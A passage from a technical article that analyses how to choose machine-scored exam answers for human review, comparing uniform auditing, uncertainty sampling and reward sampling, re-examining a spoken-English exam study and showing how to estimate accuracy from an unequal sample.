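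Kool and colleagues describe a faster way to draw the same kind of sample. An equivalent version gives each record a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, calculates $-\log(u)/w$ and selects the $n$ records with the smallest results. If we treat the cut-off, $t$, as fixed, a record's chance of falling below it is

$$1 - e^{-wt} = 1 - p^{\,t},$$

where the second form uses $w = -\log p$. The value of $t$ is whatever makes the chances add up to $n$. In the example, $t$ is about 0.8, so raters would see about 40 As, 74 Bs and 85 Cs instead of 35, 72 and 93.

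The gap widens as the budget grows:

| Budget | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | C's chance ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% | 6.3 |
| 200 | 8.1% | 24.8% | 42.6% | 5.3 |
| 400 | 19.1% | 51.3% | 75.3% | 3.9 |
| 800 | 62.3% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

*On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* (Yu, 2010) proves that, with successive draws, a larger sample always makes the inclusion probabilities more even. It also proves that they are more even still if the provider restarts the whole sample whenever a record comes up twice. In the example, restarting would give about 45 As, 76 Bs and 79 Cs.

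The chances of review can be exactly proportional to the weights only if no record's share of the total weight exceeds $1/n$, where $n$ is the budget (Foster and Hart, 2024, *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement*). Each C has a share of 0.693/298.3, so the limit is a budget of about 430. Beyond that, a C would need a chance of review above 100%, and the sampling function in pandas raises an error. Singla and colleagues tested budgets of up to 80% of the records, which would be well past the limit in this example.

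Below the limit, the matrix method has a simple exact solution because all records with the same machine score have the same weight. The provider can fix the numbers in advance at 35 As, 72 Bs and 93 Cs and draw uniformly within each score. Apart from rounding, each record's chance of review is then proportional to its weight, and the provider knows every inclusion probability, which it needs to estimate accuracy from the sample. With a larger budget, it can review every C and divide the remaining reviews between A and B in proportion to their total weights. A budget of 600 would cover 132 As, 268 Bs and all 200 Cs.

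## How many more errors it finds than uniform random auditing

In the A, B, C example from the previous section, raters can review 200 of the 1,000 records, and the matrix predicts 240 errors: 50 among the As, 90 among the Bs and 100 among the Cs. The table compares three ways of using the 200 reviews:

| Rule | As | Bs | Cs | Errors found | Accuracy after correction | Error rate of unreviewed records |
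|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random auditing | 100 | 60 | 40 | 48 | 0.808 | 24.0% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 35 | 72 | 93 | 71.5 | 0.832 | 21.1% |
| Worst score first | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0.860 | 17.5% |

Uncertainty sampling finds about 50% more errors than uniform auditing because it assigns 65 fewer reviews to As, where one review in ten finds an error, and 53 more to Cs, where one in two does. Reviewing every C finds more than twice as many errors as uniform auditing.

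The yield of 71.5 errors applies if the provider fixes the number of reviews for each score in advance. If it draws records one at a time, as in the original method, the yield falls to about 69. The yields of uniform auditing and uncertainty sampling each vary by chance with a standard deviation of about five, so uncertainty sampling would rarely find fewer errors than uniform auditing in a single exam.

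The last column matters to test-takers whose answers nobody checked. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study which answers from a language model people should review, and they give a formula that links this column to the yield. In the notation used earlier, with $k$ of the $E$ errors found in $n$ reviews of $N$ records, it is

$$\text{error rate of unreviewed records} = \frac{E}{N} \times \frac{1-k/E}{1-n/N}.$$

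Auditing a uniform random 20% of the records finds 20% of the errors on average, so the expected error rate among the unreviewed records stays at 0.24. Uncertainty sampling finds about 30% of the errors by auditing the same number of records, which lowers that rate to about 0.24 × 0.70/0.80, or 0.21.

### What determines the gain

A short formula gives the gain for any confusion matrix, as long as each record's chance of review is proportional to its weight. If the budget is small enough, this condition holds exactly when the number of records to review for each machine score is fixed in advance, and nearly holds when records are drawn one at a time.

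Let $\bar w$ and $\bar e$ be the averages of the weight and the error rate over all $N$ records. Record $i$ then has a chance of review of $n w_i/(N\bar w)$, and a review of it finds an error with probability $e_i$. The expected yield is the sum of the products:

$$\sum_i \frac{n w_i}{N \bar w}\, e_i = n \times \frac{\text{average of } w_i e_i}{\bar w}.$$

Uniform auditing yields $n\bar e$. The covariance of $w$ and $e$ is the average of $w_i e_i$ minus $\bar w \bar e$, so dividing one yield by the other gives

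$$\frac{\text{yield of uncertainty sampling}}{\text{yield of uniform auditing}} = 1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(w, e)}{\bar w\, \bar e}.$$

In the example, the average weight is 0.298, the average error rate is 0.24 and the covariance is 0.0351. The ratio is 1 + 0.0351/(0.298 × 0.24), or 1.49, which matches 71.5/48.

The averages are taken over records, so a score that the machine gives often counts for more. The covariance can't be negative if the matrix is right. It equals half the average of $(w_i-w_j)(e_i-e_j)$ over all pairs of records, and the two factors never have opposite signs because $-\log p$ rises with the error rate.

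The covariance is zero when every score has the same error rate. If a machine is wrong on 40% of the records it gives each score, 200 reviews would find 80 errors on average under either rule. The ratio depends mainly on how much the error rates differ relative to their average, and accuracy by itself has little effect. Halving the error rates in the example, to 5%, 15% and 25%, would lower the ratio only from 1.49 to 1.45.

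That suggests a quick check. For small error rates $-\log p$ is close to $e$, and the ratio is close to

$$1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } e}{\bar e}\right)^2.$$

The standard deviation of the error rate across the 1,000 records is 0.156, so the check gives 1.42. A provider that uses the error rate as the weight gets exactly this ratio. No rule based only on the machine score can exceed the highest error rate divided by the average, which is 0.50/0.24 = 2.08 in the example.

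A provider that puts estimated error rates into these formulas will tend to overstate the gain, because chance differences between rows with few records look like real ones. Suppose all six scores on a scale are equally common and each have a true error rate of 25%, and the matrix has 20 old records per row. Because the estimates differ by chance, the formula will predict a gain of roughly 15% on average when the true gain is zero. Calculating the weights from one half of the old records and the error rates from the other half removes most of this overstatement.

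### Larger budgets

At a budget of 1,000, every rule finds all 240 errors, so the advantage has to disappear somewhere along the way. The shortcut for one-at-a-time draws from the previous section shows how fast. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders (2019), in *Parallel Weighted Random Sampling*, call it the "exponential clocks method". With a cut-off of $t$, it leaves an expected share $p^{\,t}$ of a score's records unreviewed. If the machine gave score $m$ to $N_m$ records, the number of errors left is therefore about

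$$\sum_m N_m (1-p_m)\, p_m^{\,t}.$$

Setting $t$ so that the expected number of reviews equals the budget gives the yields for one-at-a-time draws:

| Budget | Uniform auditing | Uncertainty sampling | Worst score first | Uncertainty ÷ uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 1.48 |
| 200 | 48 | 69 | 100 | 1.44 |
| 400 | 96 | 131 | 160 | 1.36 |
| 800 | 192 | 218 | 220 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 1.00 |

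At $t = 1$, a record's chance of review equals its error rate, $1-p$, so each score gets as many reviews as it has errors. In the example, this means a budget of 240 reviews, made up of 50 As, 90 Bs and 100 Cs. Raters find about 82 errors, compared with 58 under uniform auditing.

The ratio falls because the Cs run out first. In the example, the first review has a 36% chance of finding an error. After about 550 reviews, the chance drops below 24%, the average for the whole set. Uncertainty sampling's lead over uniform auditing is largest at that point, about 39 errors, and then shrinks.

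Fixing in advance how many records to draw from each score delays the decline. The ratio stays at 1.49 until the budget reaches about 430, when raters are reviewing every record scored C. At a budget of 600 it is 1.34, compared with about 1.26 when records are drawn one at a time.

A provider should therefore judge a selection rule at the share of records its raters can check. Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of ranking a language model's answers to maths problems. For one model, a standard measure of ranking quality, which in effect averages over all possible shares, showed no clear difference between them. But when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, one ranking caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

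### Drawing at random or taking the worst score first

Reviewing the records with the worst scores first finds more errors than uncertainty sampling at every budget in the table short of the full set. This holds for any correct matrix. If raters review an A and skip a C, reviewing the C instead raises the expected number of errors found by 0.4, and a provider can keep making such swaps until no unreviewed record has a higher error rate than a reviewed one. The worst-first order also doesn't depend on the choice of weight, because $-\log p$ and the error rate rank the scores identically.

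One reason is to keep checking some records with each score. Suppose that after an update the machine is wrong on 30% of its As instead of 10%. A provider that reviews all 200 Cs still finds about 100 errors, as expected, and has no sign of the 100 new errors among the As. With uncertainty sampling, raters check about 35 As and find ten or eleven errors where the matrix predicted three or four. They correct about 79 errors in this exam, compared with 100 under the fixed order, but the provider learns that its matrix is out of date.

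Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that updates its fraud model after each investigation. In one version, the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In the other, it drew claims at random, with probability proportional to that prediction.

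Fraud in this simulation depended on two features of a claim. The insurer that followed the fixed order always picked claims with both features at their maximum, so it could learn their combined effect but not the effect of each. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, its estimates converged to wrong values, while estimates from random draws converged to the right ones. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that random draws always lead to the right values. An exam provider that used its reviews to update its matrix would have a simpler version of the same problem under the fixed order, because the row for C would keep improving and the row for A would never change.

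Random draws also let the provider estimate accuracy from the reviewed records, which reviewing only the Cs does not allow. Similarly, under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, financial auditors may select items that look risky or have a history of error, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population".

Drawing records at random can also limit the damage from a wrong matrix. Suppose the developers have fixed the fault behind the Cs, so that only 10% of them are now wrong, but the provider still uses the old matrix. There are now 160 errors. Reviewing every C finds 20 of them, uniform auditing finds 32 on average, and uncertainty sampling finds about 34. Uncertainty sampling finds slightly more than uniform auditing because it still selects Bs more often than As.

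In the A, B, C example, these advantages come with a large drop in errors found, 28 fewer out of 100 than with the fixed order. The drop can be much smaller. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested selection rules on US tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the Internal Revenue Service had already audited. Each rule chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, using a model's prediction of how much unpaid tax an audit would find.

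Selecting the returns with the highest predictions uncovered $43.6 million over the whole period. Drawing returns at random, with higher chances for higher predictions, uncovered $41.5 million, and drawing them uniformly at random uncovered $12.7 million. The difference between the first two amounts was small enough to be due to chance. Estimates of average unpaid tax were off by 16.4% on average when selecting the highest predictions and by 0.4% with the weighted draws. However, single estimates from the weighted draws varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 31% compared with 9%.

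Henderson and colleagues could adjust how steeply the chance of an audit rose with the predicted amount, and compared the settings that uncovered the most tax. The weight $-\log p$ has no such setting, and it rises fairly gently for scores that are right at least half the time. An exam provider could make it steeper by squaring it. In the example, raters would see about 8 As, 55 Bs and 137 Cs and find 86 errors. That would remove half of the loss and still give every record some chance of review. But raters would check very few As, and mixing in some uniform draws would cover them better.

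For a single exam with a recent confusion matrix built from plenty of records, the fixed order is the better way to correct errors. Random draws are most justified when a provider runs the same exam repeatedly, because it then needs to detect changes in the machine's errors.

### Why random errors flatter the method

Singla and colleagues tested selection rules on trained scoring models and on an artificial machine, which they made by changing some of the human scores at random. Uncertainty sampling had a far larger advantage on the artificial machine. They suggest that when errors are random, correcting single answers carries over well to the overall score. The agreement matrix points to another cause, which their paper doesn't discuss and which arises before anyone calculates an overall score.

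Suppose there are six possible scores, and a random 25% of the records move to one of the other five with equal chances. Each wrong score then has a 5% chance. If $s$ is the share of records to which humans gave a particular score, its class precision on the artificial machine is

$$p = \frac{0.75\,s}{0.75\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)}.$$

The numerator counts the records that both humans and the machine gave the score, and the second term in the denominator counts those that only the machine gave it. If humans gave a score to 500 of 1,000 records, the machine gives it to 375 of those and to 25 others, so the precision is 0.94. If humans gave it to only 10 records, the machine gives it to 7 or 8 of those and to about 50 others, so the precision is 0.13. The machine misses a quarter of the correct records in both cases, but that is 125 records for the common score, far more than the 25 it wrongly adds,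 and only 2 or 3 for the rare score, far fewer than the 50 or so it wrongly adds.

If all six scores were equally common, each would have a precision of 0.75 and uncertainty sampling would gain nothing. The whole advantage comes from the uneven mix of human scores, and in spoken-English exams the mix can be very uneven. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Speaker-Conditioned Hierarchical Modeling for Automated Speech Scoring*, give the human scores for 43,188 answers from the same exam. (Two of the six questions have identical counts, which may be a copying mistake.) None of these answers received the top score, so the next table spreads the 25% of errors evenly over the five scores that do occur:

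| Score | Share of human scores | Share of machine scores | Class precision | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 2.0% | 7.6% | 0.19 | 24.5% |
| Low B1 | 14.0% | 15.9% | 0.66 | 21.5% |
| High B1 | 58.0% | 46.1% | 0.94 | 10.5% |
| Low B2 | 25.3% | 23.7% | 0.80 | 18.7% |
| High B2 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.08 | 24.8% |

Humans gave A2 or High B2 to less than 3% of the answers. The artificial machine gives one of those scores to 14%, and those answers contain almost half of its errors. With a small budget, uncertainty sampling finds an error in about 66% of reviews, which is 2.65 times the 25% rate for uniform auditing.

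Most of this advantage disappears if the random errors are made differently. A researcher can pick about 43% of the records and shuffle the scores among those records, instead of giving records new scores with equal chances. Some records get their old score back, so about 25% of all records end up wrong, as before. Shuffling keeps each score exactly as common among the machine scores as among the human scores. The class precisions then range only from 0.57 for High B2 to 0.82 for High B1, and the ratio falls from 2.65 to 1.13.

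Both artificial machines are 75% accurate on the same answers, and neither can distinguish hard answers from easy ones. Trained scoring models, by contrast, learn from their training data which scores are rare, so they are unlikely to assign High B2 ten times as often as human raters do. They also tend to confuse neighbouring levels. A test with random errors therefore can't predict the gain from uncertainty sampling on a trained model, even one with the same accuracy.

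## The spoken-English exam study and reward sampling

A candidate score combines all of a test-taker's answers, so a machine error on one answer may not change it. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish errors that change the score from errors that don't. Singla and colleagues instead recommend reward sampling, which also takes the test-taker's other answers into account and favours records whose correction would change the candidate score.

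### The expected reward of a record

The provider weights each record $d$, with machine score $m$, by its expected reward:

$$E_R(d) = \sum_c p(c \mid m)\,\bigl|G_{d \to c} - G\bigr| + 0.001$$

Here $G$ is the current candidate score and $G_{d \to c}$ is what it would become if a human rater changed this one record to $c$. The probability $p(c \mid m)$ comes from the agreement matrix. The absolute value makes a rise and a fall count equally, and the 0.001 gives every record some chance of review. The provider then divides each weight by the total and draws without replacement, as in uncertainty sampling. This method needs little extra computation because a six-score scale has only five alternative scores to try for each record.

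Suppose that when the machine gives a 4, humans give a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.1. When it gives a 3, they give a 2 with probability 0.1, a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.2. Singla and colleagues don't publish the rule that turns the answers into a candidate score, so this example assumes it is the mean of six answer scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounding up.

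| Candidate | Machine scores | Mean | Candidate score | Expected reward of each 3 | Expected reward of each 4 | Chance that the candidate score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4 | – | 0 | 2% |
| Ben | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.67 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Carla | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.50 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 35% |

The rewards in the table leave out the added 0.001, and the last column assumes that the machine's errors on different answers are independent.

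If a rater lowers one of Ana's 4s to a 3, her mean drops to 3.83, which still rounds to 4. Raising one to a 5 doesn't change her score either, so each of her answers has an expected reward of 0. Carla's mean is exactly 3.5. Lowering one of her 4s to a 3 reduces her mean to 3.33 and her candidate score to 3. Raising one to a 5 leaves her score at 4, so the expected reward of each 4 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.2.

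Uncertainty sampling gives all 18 answers the same weight, −log 0.7, because the machine is right 70% of the time for both scores. Each candidate would get a third of the reviews on average. Under reward sampling, Carla's answers have 99% of the total weight.

Koomullil applied similar reasoning to reviewing grant descriptions, using a rule that multiplied the predicted uncertainty by the money at stake. In those data, a single text, the word "Education", covered 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion. Mislabeling it would have distorted the total about as much as mislabeling 13,000 average texts.

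### One correction at a time

The formula changes one record and holds the candidate's other answers fixed. No single one-step correction changes Ben's candidate score, so his answers get only the minimum weight of 0.001, and reward sampling almost never selects them while any of Carla's are left. But two corrections from 4 to 3 would lower his candidate score to 3, and the chance that his candidate score is wrong is 16%.

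If a rater lowered one of Ben's 4s, Ben would be in Carla's position, and a provider could recalculate the rewards and look at him again, but Singla and colleagues describe a single draw with fixed weights. A provider could instead calculate the chance that each candidate's score is wrong, as in the last column of the table, and review the candidates with the highest chances. That calculation needs an assumption about how errors on one person's answers are correlated, which the agreement matrix doesn't supply.

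Corrections can also make a candidate score less accurate. Suppose human raters would lower one of Carla's 4s to a 3 and raise one of her 3s to a 4. The two errors cancel, so her candidate score of 4 is right. If a rater reviews only the wrong 4, her candidate score falls to 3, which is wrong, even though one more of her answers is now scored correctly. The expected reward measures how far a correction would move the candidate score, but not whether it would bring that score closer to the one human raters would have produced.

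The formula has another weakness on this exam. It looks up $p(c \mid m)$ by score alone, so a given score uses the same matrix row on all six questions, even though some questions cap the score. In their companion paper on speaker-conditioned scoring, Singla and colleagues list three questions on which no candidate got a human score above High B1. Yet the printed row for Low B1 gives Low B2 a probability of 0.11. If only a rise of two or more steps would change a candidate's overall score, a Low B1 answer to one of those questions would have an expected reward of about 0.11, all of it from corrections that no rater would make. A separate matrix for each question would avoid this, but each would have only about a sixth of the old records.

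### The exam and the scoring models

The data come from the Simulated Oral Proficiency Interview (SOPI), a speaking exam in use since 1992. Candidates see six questions on a computer and have about a minute to think and two minutes to speak for each. One question, for example, asks them to describe their work environment. Two expert raters score the answers, and a third steps in if they disagree on the overall score. The dataset has eight versions of the exam, with an average of about 7,200 speakers per version. Most of the speakers are Filipino, and all have at least finished high school.

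Singla and colleagues tested the sampling rules on four trained scoring models and an artificial machine. Two of the models use BERT, a neural network that learned general patterns of English from a large body of text before being trained on exam answers. The other two use an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a transcript word by word. Each kind has a baseline version, which scores every answer separately, and a "two-stage" version, which also receives information about the same speaker's other answers. The researchers created the artificial machine's scores by changing a random 25% of the human scores.

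For each budget, the researchers sampled answers from candidates outside the training set, replaced the machine scores for those answers with the human scores already in the dataset, and recalculated the candidates' overall scores. They compared these with the overall scores calculated from human scores on every answer. Accuracy in this study is therefore the share of candidates with the right overall score. The paper doesn't report how many individual errors each rule found, so it can't be used to directly check the yields calculated in the previous section.

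### Results for the trained models

These are the averages over the four trained models:

| Measure | Rule | No review | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Uniform random auditing | 0.660 | 0.690 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.853 |
| | Uncertainty sampling | 0.660 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.870 |
| | Reward sampling | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.820 | 0.883 | 0.913 |
| QWK | Uniform random auditing | 0.568 | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.715 | 0.800 |
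| | Uncertainty sampling | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.813 |
| | Reward sampling | 0.568 | 0.660 | 0.758 | 0.843 | 0.883 |

Reward sampling does best on both measures, for every trained model and at every budget. When it selects 20% of the answers for review, 82% of candidates have the right overall score. Interpolating between the table's columns suggests that uniform auditing would need to cover about 51% of the answers to reach the same level, and uncertainty sampling about 45%. For one version of the exam, with 7,200 candidates and 43,200 answers, reward sampling would need 8,640 human ratings and uniform auditing about 22,000.

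The advantage of reward sampling is largest at small and moderate budgets. As the budget rises from 40% to 60%, raters review a third of the remaining answers but remove only about a quarter of the remaining wrong candidate scores. Drawing uniformly from the unreviewed answers might do as well. We would roughly expect this from the formula, because once raters have seen most of the records with a noticeable expected reward, the rest have weights close to 0.001 and the draw among them is nearly uniform.

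Uncertainty sampling barely improves on uniform auditing. At budgets of 20% and 40%, its gain in accuracy is about 1.16 times uniform auditing's, or one more candidate scored correctly in every 100 at 20% and two more at 40%. The small lead is fairly consistent across the four models and four budgets in the table, with uncertainty sampling more accurate in 13 of the 16 comparisons, tied in two and less accurate in one.

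Uncertainty sampling has a slightly lower QWK than uniform auditing at small budgets. At 10%, it scores lower for three of the four models and ties for the other. At 20%, it scores lower for all four, by 0.01 to 0.03. The two rules are about level at 40%, and uncertainty sampling is slightly ahead at 60%.

Correcting only one of two errors that cancel out may explain this, though Singla and colleagues don't test it. A2 is the lowest score in the data, so correcting a wrong A2 always raises it. If A2 is one of a model's least reliable scores, uncertainty sampling sends many A2s to raters. A weak candidate may have one answer scored too low, at A2, and another scored too high, at High B1. Raters are then likely to raise the A2 and never see the High B1, which leaves the candidate's overall score too high. The reverse can happen to strong candidates. Overall scores would then bunch towards the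 middle of the scale, and QWK could fall even as the number of exact matches rose.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable mismatch when choosing which of a language model's answers humans should review to estimate its quality. One dataset covered 19 question-answering systems, each answering the same 1,000 questions. Sampling rules that estimated individual systems' quality more accurately did not always make it easier to pick the best system, because that choice depends on the differences between systems. An exam provider should likewise test a selection rule on the scores it reports. If the exam reports only an overall result, the comparison above favours reward sampling. If it also reports a score for each answer, reward sampling may leave many wrong scores uncorrected, and the exam study doesn't show how many.

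### The artificial machine

The ranking changes on the artificial machine, which starts with the right overall score for 72% of candidates:

| Measure | Rule | No review | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Uniform random auditing | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | Uncertainty sampling | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| | Reward sampling | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
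| QWK | Uniform random auditing | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| | Uncertainty sampling | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | Reward sampling | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

At a budget of 20%, uncertainty sampling raises accuracy by 18 percentage points, which is 4 points more than reward sampling. Uniform auditing raises it by 4. Singla and colleagues write that reward sampling outperforms both other rules "in each model", but their figures for the artificial machine contradict this.

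The artificial machine also affects the best-known numbers from the study. The abstract gives average accuracy gains at a budget of 30%: 8.6% for uniform auditing, 12.2% for uncertainty sampling and 19.8% for reward sampling. These averages include the artificial machine. The paper's table of results has no column for 30%, but the midpoint between its figures for 20% and 40% gives a reasonable check:

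| Rule | Published average | Midpoint, all five machines | Midpoint, four trained models | Midpoint, artificial machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random auditing | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 12.2 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 19.5 |
| Reward sampling | 19.8 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

The match shows that the published gains are percentage points. Reward sampling raised accuracy from about 67% to about 87%, a relative increase of 29%. The midpoint for reward sampling is slightly below the published figure because its gains slow between the 20% and 40% budgets, so a straight line between them runs below the true curve. The same is true for QWK, where the midpoint is 23.9 points and the published gain is 25.6.

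Leaving out the artificial machine hardly changes the result for reward sampling, but it cuts uncertainty sampling's average lead over uniform auditing from 3.9 points across all five machines to 1.5 points across the four trained ones. The artificial machine accounts for about 70% of the five-machine lead, although no exam would use it. The 1.5-point lead is therefore the better guide for a provider deciding whether uncertainty sampling is worth the effort.

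### Two explanations for the gap

Singla and colleagues suggest that corrections to single answers carry over better to the overall score when errors are random. The uniform auditing results allow a test of this idea because a uniform sample finds the same share of errors whatever their pattern.

According to Singla and colleagues' companion paper, the baseline BERT model gave the right score to an average of 3.74 of each candidate's six answers, or 62%. Reviewing 40% of the answers at random corrects about 40% of the errors, which raises accuracy on single answers by about 15 points. Candidate accuracy rose by 12 points. For the artificial machine, the same amount of review raises accuracy on single answers by 10 points, and candidate accuracy rose by 8. In both cases, the gain in candidate accuracy was about four fifths of the gain on single answers. For the two-stage BERT model, it was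 about nine tenths. These fractions are rough because the accuracies on single answers may come from a different set of test candidates, but they provide no evidence that correcting random errors generally produces a larger gain in candidate accuracy for the same gain on single answers.

The uneven matrix described in the previous section fits the results better. With the same mix of human scores and a 20% budget, uncertainty sampling would find about 46% of the artificial machine's errors, compared with 20% for uniform auditing. Roughly four in five of the errors it found would be on answers the machine scored A2 or High B2, the two rarest scores.

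That is 2.3 times as many errors, less than the 4.5-fold difference in candidate accuracy. The size of the errors probably explains much of the remaining difference. When the artificial machine wrongly gives an A2 or High B2, it is off by about two steps on average, because most answers deserve a score in the middle. Its other errors average about 1.2 steps. Uncertainty sampling therefore finds more errors on this machine, and those errors are more likely to have changed a candidate score. Singla and colleagues are right in this limited sense that gains on the machine's single answers carry over well, but this is because of the mix of scores and the way the researchers corrupted them.

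The one matrix they print may itself describe the artificial machine. They don't say which machine it belongs to, but random corruption leaves a recognisable pattern. When such a machine wrongly gives a Low B1, the human scores behind those errors should appear in the same proportions as in the exam as a whole. In the printed row they nearly do:

| Human score | Share of the errors in the Low B1 row | Share of all human scores other than Low B1 |
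|---|---|---|
| A2 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| High B1 | 69% | 67% |
| Low B2 | 28% | 29% |
| High B2 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Another cell supports the same conclusion. In a blog post on the method, *Bringing humans into the loop in Automated Scoring* (2021), Sriram Krishna, one of the study's authors, notes that the machine in this matrix is right 95% of the time when it gives High B1. The calculation for random corruption gives 94%. A trained model that is right on about two thirds of all answers could also reach 95% on one score, but it would have to do much worse on the others.

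If the printed matrix belongs to the artificial machine, it exaggerates how well uncertainty sampling can separate good scores from bad ones on a real exam. The trained models' matrices may still be somewhat uneven, because the companion paper's training procedure gave extra weight to errors on rare scores, which could lead a model to assign those scores too often. Singla and colleagues don't print these matrices, so we can't calculate what gain to expect.

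### Limits of the study

The results table has no error bars, and the paper doesn't report the number of test candidates or whether each figure comes from one draw or an average of several. If the test set was a fifth of one version of the exam, as in the companion paper, it had about 1,440 candidates. An accuracy of 0.80 would then have a standard error of about 0.01, and repeated draws with the same rule could easily differ by another 0.01. Reward sampling's lead of about 10 points at budgets of 20% and 40% is far too large to be due to chance. The differences of 1 or 2 points between uncertainty sampling and uniform auditing are harder to trust for any single model. The four models aren't four independent tests, because they score the same exam.

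The study also treats the human scores as the truth. The simulated rater always gives the score that the researchers use to judge the result, so a review can never introduce a new error. In practice, a single rater would re-score the answer and might disagree with the score two experts had agreed on. The companion paper found that all its models were less accurate on answers where the two experts disagreed, so reviews that target machine errors will tend to pick up some of these disputed answers. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) argues that developers should judge a speaking scorer by its agreement with human raters while allowing for the raters' unreliability.

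Disagreement between human raters matters more as machines improve. The scoring models in the study date from 2021 or earlier, and even the best gave almost a third of candidates the wrong overall score. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested language models on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students, with two human grades for each. The best of 171 set-ups had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks. That difference includes both graders' errors, so these figures don't prove that the machine graded better than either person. But replacing such a machine's score with one rater's would often change the mark by no more than two people normally disagree. That alone would make the accuracy gains from human checking smaller than in the study, whichever rule chose the records.

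All the results come from one speaking exam with mostly Filipino candidates, and agreement between machine and human marks can vary between settings. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared marks from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 with human marks at three British universities (Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham). Agreement differed between the universities, and no model was best throughout. The advantage of reward sampling also depends on how an exam combines its answers. With only two answers, almost any correction could change the candidate score, and there would be less to gain from looking at the rest.

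### Later work

Singla and colleagues released their code, but nobody appears to have published a replication or direct follow-up of the study between 2022 and late 2026. The evidence for the size of reward sampling's advantage therefore comes from one set of experiments, run by the people who proposed the method.

Later research on choosing answers for human review has mostly used confidence scores for individual records. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) sends a short written answer to a human grader if the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) does similar work with language models. Neither paper tests the matrix method or reward sampling.

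The method most similar to reward sampling is targeted double scoring, which some providers of professional licensing exams use. A response gets a second, independent rating if its first rating falls in a range where a second would make the pass-fail decision considerably more reliable. In *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders*, Miao, Sinharay and colleagues (2023) checked the ranges used in one such exam and concluded that they were effective. One of their two approaches was decision theory, which weighs the consequences of wrong decisions. Sinharay, Johnson and colleagues (2023) treated that approach separately in *Targeted Double Scoring of Performance Tasks Using a Decision-Theoretic Approach*.

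Like reward sampling, targeted double scoring has human raters check the cases where their work could change the outcome, but exam staff need only a list of score ranges to apply it. It suits exams with one pass mark. The SOPI has several boundaries between grades, and a candidate can be close to any of them, so a provider would need a score range around each boundary or a calculation like the expected reward.

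## Measuring accuracy from an unequal sample

Once raters have reviewed 200 records, the provider may want to use the results to report the machine's accuracy. After uncertainty sampling, it can't simply report the share of those records that the machine scored correctly. In the example with scores A, B and C, raters see about 35 As, 72 Bs and 93 Cs. The machine is right on about 128 of those 200 records, or 64%, but on 76% of all 1,000.

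The two figures differ because Cs make up a fifth of all records but almost half of the reviewed ones. A selection rule that is better at finding errors produces a sample in which the machine appears less accurate.

### Weighting each score by its share

The provider can remove this bias by working out the class precision of each score separately and then weighting it by that score's share of all records. If the machine gave score $m$ to $N_m$ of the $N$ records, and was right on a share $\hat p_m$ of the reviewed ones, the estimate is

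$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_m \frac{N_m}{N}\,\hat p_m.$$

In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.76 on average.

The estimate is unbiased because records with the same machine score are chosen for review at random. Every A has the same chance of review, so the 35 reviewed As are a uniform random sample of the 500. The shares $N_m/N$ are known exactly, since the provider has a machine score for every record.

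The old agreement matrix influenced only how many records of each score went to raters. It isn't part of the formula, so an outdated matrix makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If a machine update has lowered the precision of A from 0.9 to 0.7, about 70% of the reviewed As will be right, and the estimate will fall to about 0.66, the new true value.

The same calculation gives the accuracy of the scores test-takers receive after corrections. The provider knows exactly how many errors raters corrected, so it divides that number by $N$ and adds the result to the estimated accuracy of the machine scores. With 71.5 corrections on average, accuracy rises from 0.76 to about 0.83, and the uncertainty of the estimate stays the same.

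QWK needs the same weighting, for both the squared differences and the distribution of human scores, but it is more sensitive to chance. Each reviewed A represents about 14 As, so one that is off by four steps counts as about 14 such errors in the estimate.

### Counting a record more than once

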